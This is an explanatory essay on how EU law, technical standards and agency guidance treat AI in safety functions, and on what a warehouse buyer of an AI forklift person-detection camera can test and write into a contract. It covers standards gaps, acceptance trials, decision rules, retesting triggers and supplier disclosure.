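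It can be hard to tell whether a system like the vessel's controller is covered. The 2026 Regulation defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Under its preamble, AI intended solely for performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A supplier could therefore call the controller an optimiser, but a regulator could reply that its failure endangers people, since it can make accidents about 19 times as frequent by increasing demands on the trip. The Act's list of critical infrastructure also omits chemical plants as such, so the same controller might be high-risk in a gas network but not in a chemical works. The plant's owner would still have duties under other safety laws.

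### Why the EU moved machinery, and what workers could lose

Before the 2026 change, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines. Now only a few of the Act's articles do, and Article 15 is not one of them. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in an existing law. The new requirements must reflect Article 15, the other high-risk requirements, and the Act's duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

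In the meantime, the forklift will still be subject to the Machinery Regulation, which from 20 January 2027 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service, but it fits a network with fixed parameters less well, so some suppliers may argue that a fixed network does not need the outside assessment.

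The argument for the move to machinery law is that two laws would otherwise have covered the same device. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects humans. The manufacturer might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. In principle, a single assessment under machinery law will now be enough.

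Duplicate assessments would be costly, especially for a small manufacturer. But the AI Act already allowed companies to build its checks into their existing risk and quality procedures. The preamble to the 2026 Regulation describes the Act's requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating them". The EU could probably have removed much of the extra paperwork by giving clearer guidance on combined assessments, as it has promised to do for other products.

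Trade unions, whose members work beside these machines, could object that the EU has exchanged duties already in law for duties the Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP also notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The 2026 Regulation does require a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The European Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act by objecting within two months (see the text quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). But they cannot amend it, and if they blocked a weak one, workers would have to wait for a replacement. The change for machinery did not itself cause the wait until August 2028, since the AI Act's duties for other products start on the same day.

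### The missing European standards

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities treat products that follow it as meeting the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Companies can use other evidence instead, but they then have to show that their product meets those requirements.

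The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, the only harmonised standard available was one on quality management. It covers a company's procedures and sets no detection rate, so a company could comply fully and still have a camera that misses people in dust.

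The robustness standard has changed its number, which explains why sources disagree about it. It began as Part 2 of the EN 18229 series, under the title "Accuracy and robustness". That title still appears on one project page from DIN, the German standards body, but the abstract beneath it describes a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's July list also gives Part 2 as transparency. Another DIN page now lists accuracy as Part 4, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5, with the planned number DIN EN 18229-5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before Article 15 begins to apply to critical infrastructure, and DIN lists no draft of the robustness part.

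The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282, went out for consultation in May 2026, and CEN's consultation in Lithuania closed on 14 July. The draft supports Article 15's duty on attacks and covers the same five threats. It has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. It also covers adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

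The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change from what is typical, so a bright printed patch on a vest might not qualify. Its definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, so a sensible tester would use that one. The draft lets providers use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their documents. It does not guarantee protection against every attack. It also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a supplier could satisfy it with a well-tested vessel controller even if an intruder could still log in to the plant's computers.

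To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. This is reasonable for minor corrections, but a serious objection to a test method could remain unresolved while companies already use the standard to show compliance. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, has also called for greater openness about how the standards are developed, in a notice from 27 November titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

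These drafts also matter for the forklift, because until standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements.

### The guidance from nine agencies

The voluntary guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 is the main official statement of good practice for AI near industrial equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the site needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe measures.

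The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. Their example is a hypothetical system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It must cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent to count as a success. Setting such targets before buying is useful because a disappointed owner cannot then quietly lower them. But the agencies require only that false alarms be "rare", which two engineers could interpret very differently.

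Once a system is running, the agencies recommend logging its inputs, outputs and decisions, and attacking it regularly to find weaknesses. Operators should know in which states it fails and how many false alarms it raises compared with real events. That comparison would have shown that about 98 per cent of the forklift monitor's alarms were false. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved.

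Their firmest advice is that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, mainly because they can give plausible but false answers. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A tester who sees the model close a valve correctly once can't assume it will do so again. Developers can turn off much of this randomness, but the model would still give false answers, and would repeat them more consistently.

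Language models have improved greatly since the guidance came out and may now make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that alone does not make them suitable for safety decisions. To show that a model fails dangerously less than once per million hours, an owner would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, but suppliers often replace their models within months. The guidance does not rule out a model that suggests a cause for an alarm while an operator and the trip keep control.

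The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification industrial sites need. They also doubt whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology. They set no acceptable failure rate, so an owner who follows all their advice may still need a risk assessment to decide whether the forklift's camera misses too many people.

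### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the strictest numerical limits. Under European certification rules for large aircraft, a failure condition that could cause a catastrophe may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause such a condition. Nobody can show by testing that software meets this limit, so regulators rely heavily on development assurance, in which engineers trace every requirement through the design and code to a test. The process is more rigorous for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

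A neural network breaks this chain, so a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes an alternative called learning assurance. The developer defines the operational design domain, then shows that the data cover it and that the trained model works on new data. The developer must also show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one that passed. The paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It excludes more autonomous systems and models that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications.

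The 2026 Regulation keeps aviation's existing authorities in charge. When the Commission writes rules on AI safety components for aircraft, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. This is looser than the wording for machinery, where the new rules must ensure that those requirements "are reflected".

Nuclear regulators put more weight on what happens if the AI fails. In a 2024 joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the British, Canadian and US regulators advise designers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They also recognise that an AI component's probability of failure is hard to quantify, so a design should keep the plant safe even when the component is wrong.

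The international nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggests one failure in 10,000 demands as a suitable limit on the reliability claimed for any single software-based system, even one of the highest quality. Designers who need better reliability have to add a different system. It would be hard to justify a more generous limit for a learned model than for carefully specified software.

The difference between the two industries partly reflects their equipment. A reactor's shutdown system can act on a few measurements, such as temperature and neutron levels, so a neural network would add little. Finding a runway in a camera image can't be done with a simple threshold, so regulators need some way to assess learned models if aircraft are to have that function. The vessel is like the reactor in this respect, and the forklift is like the aircraft.

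### Exclude it, add evidence, or compare it with what it replaces

Some engineers would keep AI out of safety functions altogether. Lundteigen reads the current IEC 61508 this way, and the nine agencies take this position on language models. The main advantage is that engineers already know how to verify the simple devices that remain. Leaving AI out has almost no drawback for the vessel, because a fixed threshold detects high pressure well. But the forklift still needs a way to avoid hitting people. Without AI, the owner would have to use a scanner that stops for every obstacle, fence people out of the aisles, or rely on a driver who may not see them.

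ISO/IEC TR 5469, the AI Act and EASA's work all leave room for AI in safety functions if developers supply additional evidence. This allows useful systems that would not meet the older standards, and it gives developers a reason to improve their methods. But nobody has yet agreed how much evidence is enough. Until the robustness standard appears, two assessors could examine the same forklift test and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

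Others would judge AI against the person or device it replaces, as GAMAB does. They argue that rejecting an imperfect machine can lead to more deaths if the people it would replace are worse. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Comparison also requires far less testing. If drivers fail to brake for one person in 500, about 1,500 crossings without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that the camera does better, whereas the SIL 2 example required about 60 million.

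A camera could easily be better than the drivers and still fail that test. If it misses one person in 1,000 on average, it has about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 crossings without a miss. A longer test that allows some misses would be fairer. The owner would also have to measure the drivers' performance in the same aisles, including the accidents they prevent by slowing down or making eye contact.

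An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose the drivers miss 0.2 per cent of the people crossing, regardless of clothing. The camera misses 2 per cent of people in reflective vests, who make up 4 per cent of those crossing, and 0.02 per cent of everyone else.

Camera: 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.099 per cent missed

The camera halves the overall miss rate, but people in vests are ten times as likely to be missed as before. Few of them would accept the lower average as a justification, particularly if their employer had told them to wear the vests for safety. A fair comparison therefore has to cover each exposed group separately.

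The comparison does not lower the requirement when the AI would replace a certified device. A network that took over from the vessel's trip would have to match the trip's reliability on every kind of demand, and proving that it did would probably take much more evidence.

Matching a careful driver is a sensible minimum for the forklift, but it is not enough to make the risk tolerable. If a £10,000 scanner would prevent most of the remaining deaths, the owner should fit it even if the camera already outperforms every driver in the warehouse. With the scanner as the safety function and the camera as an extra, the owner can follow the existing standards and still benefit from the network. The choice is hardest in aisles so narrow that a scanner would stop the truck at every rack. The owner must then either keep people out or rely on a camera as the main protection, and standards bodies have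 yet to define the evidence needed to justify relying on the camera.

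## What buyers can check and require

Standards bodies have not yet settled how much evidence is enough, but the warehouse owner still has to decide whether to buy the forklift camera. Predicting how often the camera will miss someone in this building takes information from both the developer and the owner. The developer has the model, the training data and all the test results, including those from versions that failed, while the owner knows which aisles are dim, how often people crouch at the low shelves and who wears reflective vests.

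| Question | From the developer | From the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the network been trained for these conditions? | Sources of the training images, and what they leave out | A survey of lighting, clothing, stock and shelving |
| How often will it miss someone? | Miss rate in each condition, with the number of trials | How often each condition occurs |
| Could someone fool it? | Results of attacks by testers who knew the network in full | Who can enter the building, and what they might gain |
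| Will the truck stop in time? | Time from image to brake signal | Speeds, loads, floors and the state of the brakes |

A third company, the integrator, often fits the camera to the truck. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to define the roles of the AI system's maker, the equipment supplier and the integrator. If those roles are undefined, the camera's maker can blame an accident on the mounting, and the integrator can blame it on the network.

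### From the written domain to the gap analysis

The buyer should define the operational design domain before asking for bids, because a buyer who starts from a supplier's brochure tends to copy the supplier's limits. In the request for bids, the buyer can then ask each developer for test results in every listed condition, the software version tested, the number of earlier versions that failed, and an attack report that includes the threat model.

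The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to hand over signed and dated test reports by the time of delivery, but a buyer comparing three cameras needs them months earlier.

In a gap analysis, the buyer compares the developer's tests with the site. Suppose the developer's report covers 10,000 crossings.

| Condition | Crossings in the test | Misses | Share of crossings on site |
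| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright, in ordinary clothes | 9,400 | 5 | 65% |
| Crouching | 500 | 5 | 30% |
| Reflective vest | 100 | 0 | 4% |
| Cold store, with a misted lens | 0 | None recorded | 1% |

The overall detection rate is 99.9 per cent, as advertised. The camera missed nobody in 100 crossings by people in vests, but that rules out only miss rates above about 3 per cent. At that rate, missed people in vests would make up 0.12 per cent of all crossings on site (0.04 × 3 per cent), which is more than the advertised miss rate of 0.1 per cent for everyone. Nobody has tested the camera in the cold store, so it might miss everyone there, which would be 1 per cent of all crossings.

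The buyer can ask for more tests with vests and keep the trucks out of the cold store until someone has tested the camera there. The problem with crouching is already well measured, so moving popular stock off the low shelves may help more than another test.

### Tests at the factory and on site

In a factory acceptance test, the buyer's engineers test the finished truck at the supplier's premises. They check that it runs the software version named in the reports, then push a dummy into its path while it drives at full speed with a full load. Faults are much cheaper to fix at this stage than after delivery.

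A site acceptance test repeats these runs in the warehouse, where the sunlight, floors and racks may be different. *How to Evaluate AI Safety Cameras*, a guide from the supplier ELOKON, suggests driving from a dark aisle into the glare of a sunlit loading dock, working in thick dust, and testing while the truck reverses and turns. These tests are sensible, although a supplier has an interest in recommending tests that its products pass. Supporting a failure rate below one in 100 takes 299 runs without a failure, or about ten hours at two minutes each, so the next step has to supply many more cases.

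For four weeks, a driver operates the truck while the camera only records what it would have done. At twenty crossings an hour and eight hours a day, twenty working days give 3,200 crossings. The camera's log has no entry for a person the network missed, so the buyer needs a separate record, such as video from a second camera, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the network's answers. The driver should not see the camera's warnings either, because drivers may start to rely on them. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, points out that drivers remain responsible for using such machines safely because technical measures cannot fully remove the risk of collision.

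Before the camera is allowed to control the brake, staff should rehearse its failure in an empty aisle. Someone triggers one of the failures from the earlier fallback tests, or unplugs the internet connection, without telling the shift which failure to expect. The drill ends only when staff have moved the truck out of the way and restored a working software version. It can reveal that the only person able to do this works for the supplier and is unavailable during the shift because of the time difference.

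### A decision rule fixed in advance

The Commission's clauses require the supplier to test against measures and probability thresholds defined beforehand. The buyer's four-week trial needs them defined beforehand too. Suppose the warehouse keeps a laser scanner as the safety function and uses the camera as an extra. The buyer would accept a camera that misses 0.1 per cent of people, but not one that misses 0.34 per cent, the rate calculated earlier for a building where many people crouch. The figures below compare two possible rules for the 3,200 crossings, assuming that misses are independent.

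| Accept the camera if it misses | Chance that the 0.1 per cent camera passes | Chance that the 0.34 per cent camera passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 4 people | 78% | 2% |
| At most 6 people | 96% | 8% |

The first rule rejects a good camera about one time in five, and the second accepts more poor ones. The buyer and supplier should agree on a rule before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, if the camera misses five people, the supplier could argue that a limit of six is reasonable.

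The contract should also limit repeat trials. Under the second rule, a supplier allowed to test the poor camera three times would have about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once. The rule should also limit false stops and state the consequence of failing, such as a refund or a narrower domain at a lower price.

### Terms for the contract

The nine agencies advise owners to negotiate several terms with suppliers of operational technology. These terms do not include control over updates, but CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buying guide written with other agencies, recommends products that let owners decide when to install patches. For the forklift, the main terms would work as follows.

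| Term | Effect on the forklift |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure of embedded AI | The supplier states which functions use a neural network, who made it and where it runs |
| Notice of known faults | If the camera misses people in vests at another warehouse, this buyer hears about it |
| Control over updates | Nobody installs a new network until the buyer has tested it |
| Operation without a cloud connection | The truck still detects people when the internet fails |
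| Right to switch AI features off | Staff can turn the network off without waiting for the supplier |

Disclosure matters because some industrial devices now have built-in AI, and the owner may not know that it is there or that it needs the internet. A truck that has to wait for an answer from a remote server also travels farther before it stops.

Buyers who have the right to switch the AI off also need a plan for what happens next. On the vessel, the conventional controller takes over. On a forklift without a scanner, switching off the AI removes the only automatic protection for people in the truck's path, so the truck should not move until a driver takes the controls.

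A buyer who holds back every update for a four-week trial also delays security patches, which leaves known weaknesses open to intruders. The contract can reduce this problem by requiring the supplier to deliver security patches separately from changes to the network. *Secure by Demand* also advises buyers to look for suppliers who test patches in configurations like the customer's, provide a way to recover from a bad patch and state how long they will support the product. The support period matters because a truck may last longer than its camera's software support.

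The Commission's clauses add rights that are useful to any buyer. If the buyer asks, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may interview the supplier's staff and use an independent auditor. The buyer pays the auditor and normally covers the supplier's reasonable costs, but does not have to cover those costs if the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations.

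However, the annex for accuracy levels is blank. A buyer who signs without filling it in gets little more than a promise of "appropriate" accuracy. For the forklift, the annex should state the miss rate for each condition and the decision rule.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* is a non-binding working document for public bodies, with a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes the clauses as fast becoming a reference for private contracts. IEEE's *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*, published in May 2025, covers government purchasing from defining the problem to carrying out the contract.

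A warehouse buying two trucks can't dictate terms to a large manufacturer, but it can ask every bidder the same questions and choose one that answers them, or buy jointly with other warehouses. Even a strong contract only assigns duties and costs, so it may get the warehouse a refund after an accident but can't undo the injury to a person the truck hit.

### Changes that cancel earlier evidence

Every test result applies to a particular network, camera position and site. Motec advertises that its person-detection camera accepts software updates and that expert customers can install their own algorithms. Two cameras with the same model number could therefore contain different networks, and a test of one might not apply to the other.

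ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they supply to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The buyer can compare the hash of the model on each truck with the one recorded during the tests. ETSI also says developers should treat a major update as a new version, test its security again and give customers early access to try it.

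Moving a camera can do as much harm as changing the network. Suppose the forklift's camera is 2.1 metres above the floor and the lower edge of its view points 30 degrees below horizontal. At a distance of 3 metres, it sees everything more than 0.37 metres above the floor. If a pallet knocks the camera so that it tilts up by 5 degrees, it sees only what is above 0.70 metres at that distance, and much of a crouching person disappears from the image.

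A new product line can change the site even if the truck stays the same. Garden furniture on low shelves makes more people crouch, and rolls of reflective film may cause false stops. On the vessel, a new feedstock may change how quickly the pressure rises. The earlier handover tests would then no longer show that the conventional controller can take over in time.

The buyer doesn't need to repeat every test after every change, only those whose assumptions no longer hold.

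| Trigger | Minimum retest |
| --- | --- |
| New version of the network | All stored test images, then the site runs and the trial without control |
| Camera moved, replaced or knocked | Mounting gauge, then dummy runs across the whole field of view |
| Higher speed, heavier loads or different brakes | Stopping distances, and detection at the new speed |
| New stock, shelving or uniforms | A new count of site conditions, and tests of any the developer did not cover |
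| A new attack, or easier access to the site | The attack test |
| A miss or failed stop at any customer's site | The condition in which it happened |

The Commission's clauses would miss some of these triggers, so the buyer needs a separate list. The clauses require a new assessment when the supplier substantially modifies the system, but their definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the supplier planned for in the first assessment. They may not cover monthly retraining or a camera that the buyer's own mechanic moved.

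Frequent updates can make the whole sequence impossible. If the supplier changes the network every month and the trial takes four weeks, the truck will hardly ever run a version that has finished its trial. A contract could limit the supplier to one planned network change a year, with exceptions for fixing dangerous faults.

### What buyers get in practice

There is little public evidence on which test results industrial buyers receive. The most detailed figures come from the March 2026 survey by Kube and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal. It assessed published papers on robotic foundation models, which are a buyer's main source of information before speaking to a supplier.

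The best-scoring model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 18 of the 149 criteria for industrial use (12 per cent). It met 44 per cent of those on adaptability, 6 per cent of those on safety and compliance, and none on precision, real-time performance or integration. Of all 324 models, only 3.4 per cent met at least one safety criterion and 4.9 per cent met at least one on real-time performance, while 49 per cent met the criterion for handling several tasks. About 81 per cent of the papers contained something relevant to the criterion for reacting safely in real time, but only one model met it.

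The language model's instructions were cautious, but its scores may be less harsh than they suggest. In the check against an expert, which covered only three papers, it missed 22.6 per cent of the criteria that the expert marked as met but credited others that the expert did not, for a total of 32 against the expert's 31. The scores cover only published research, and a supplier may have better evidence that it keeps private. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a buyer should expect plenty of material on what a robot can do and very little on how it stops safely.

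Buyers may also lack the experience to judge what they receive. DGUV forum (2026), the journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a 2025 survey of 277 workplace safety specialists whose private and professional use of AI differed clearly. In private, 68 per cent used it to some extent and 20 per cent used it heavily, but using a chatbot at home is poor preparation for reading a detection report. The specialists were attending professional forums, so they may not be typical.

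Products differ in the functions they offer. VBG's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German guide to detecting people around forklifts, lists active braking as an optional feature of AI cameras. A buyer might therefore order a "person-detection camera" and get one that only warns the driver.

### Independent assessment, its cost and trade secrets

An independent assessor can examine the network under a confidentiality agreement, which most buyers could not do even if the developer let them. One assessment can also serve every customer, but certification favours large makers and products that seldom change. If an assessment costs £60,000, a maker that sells 1,000 trucks adds £60 to the price of each, while one that sells 20 adds £3,000. A maker that changes the network every month and pays for a full assessment each time would spend £720,000 a year.

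A certificate's value depends on what the assessor tested. German test bodies have written a test principle, GS-BAU-70, for certifying safety-related assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles. According to an article in DGUV forum, such systems let companies benefit from AI without a rigorous proof of safety. Doing without that proof is reasonable for a camera that helps a driver or works alongside a scanner, but a certificate for an assistance system is not evidence that the network can be the truck's only protection.

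Assessors also lack agreed methods for the harder case. According to *Dependable Person Detection*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, existing documents mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software. They give little guidance on which models to use, how to reduce their errors or which measurements would show they are safe. The head of the accident insurers' association wrote in DGUV forum (2025) that testing AI for machine guarding is complex and still needs a lot of research.

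Some companies offer outside testing without a formal certificate. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes how the company uses stress tests and attacks to find the conditions in which a model fails, then sets operating limits based on those conditions. Advai acknowledges that its tests are not exhaustive and need repeating as threats change. The account gives no results, so a buyer can't tell from it how well the limits work on site.

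Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. An intruder could learn from a full attack report which printed pattern hides a person from the system, the training images may show identifiable workers, and a competitor could use detailed outputs to copy the network. ETSI advises developers to check that a model's outputs don't let customers reconstruct its private details. But it says developers should share their test findings with the organisations that will operate the system.

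The developer can meet these aims together by giving the buyer the miss rate for each condition, the threat model and the attack success rate for each patch size, while showing the network and the patches only to the assessor. A developer who withholds even the success rates has given the buyer no reason to believe the camera resists attack.

The buyer can share half its site images to help the developer adapt the network, but it should hold back the rest so that the test uses images the network has not trained on.
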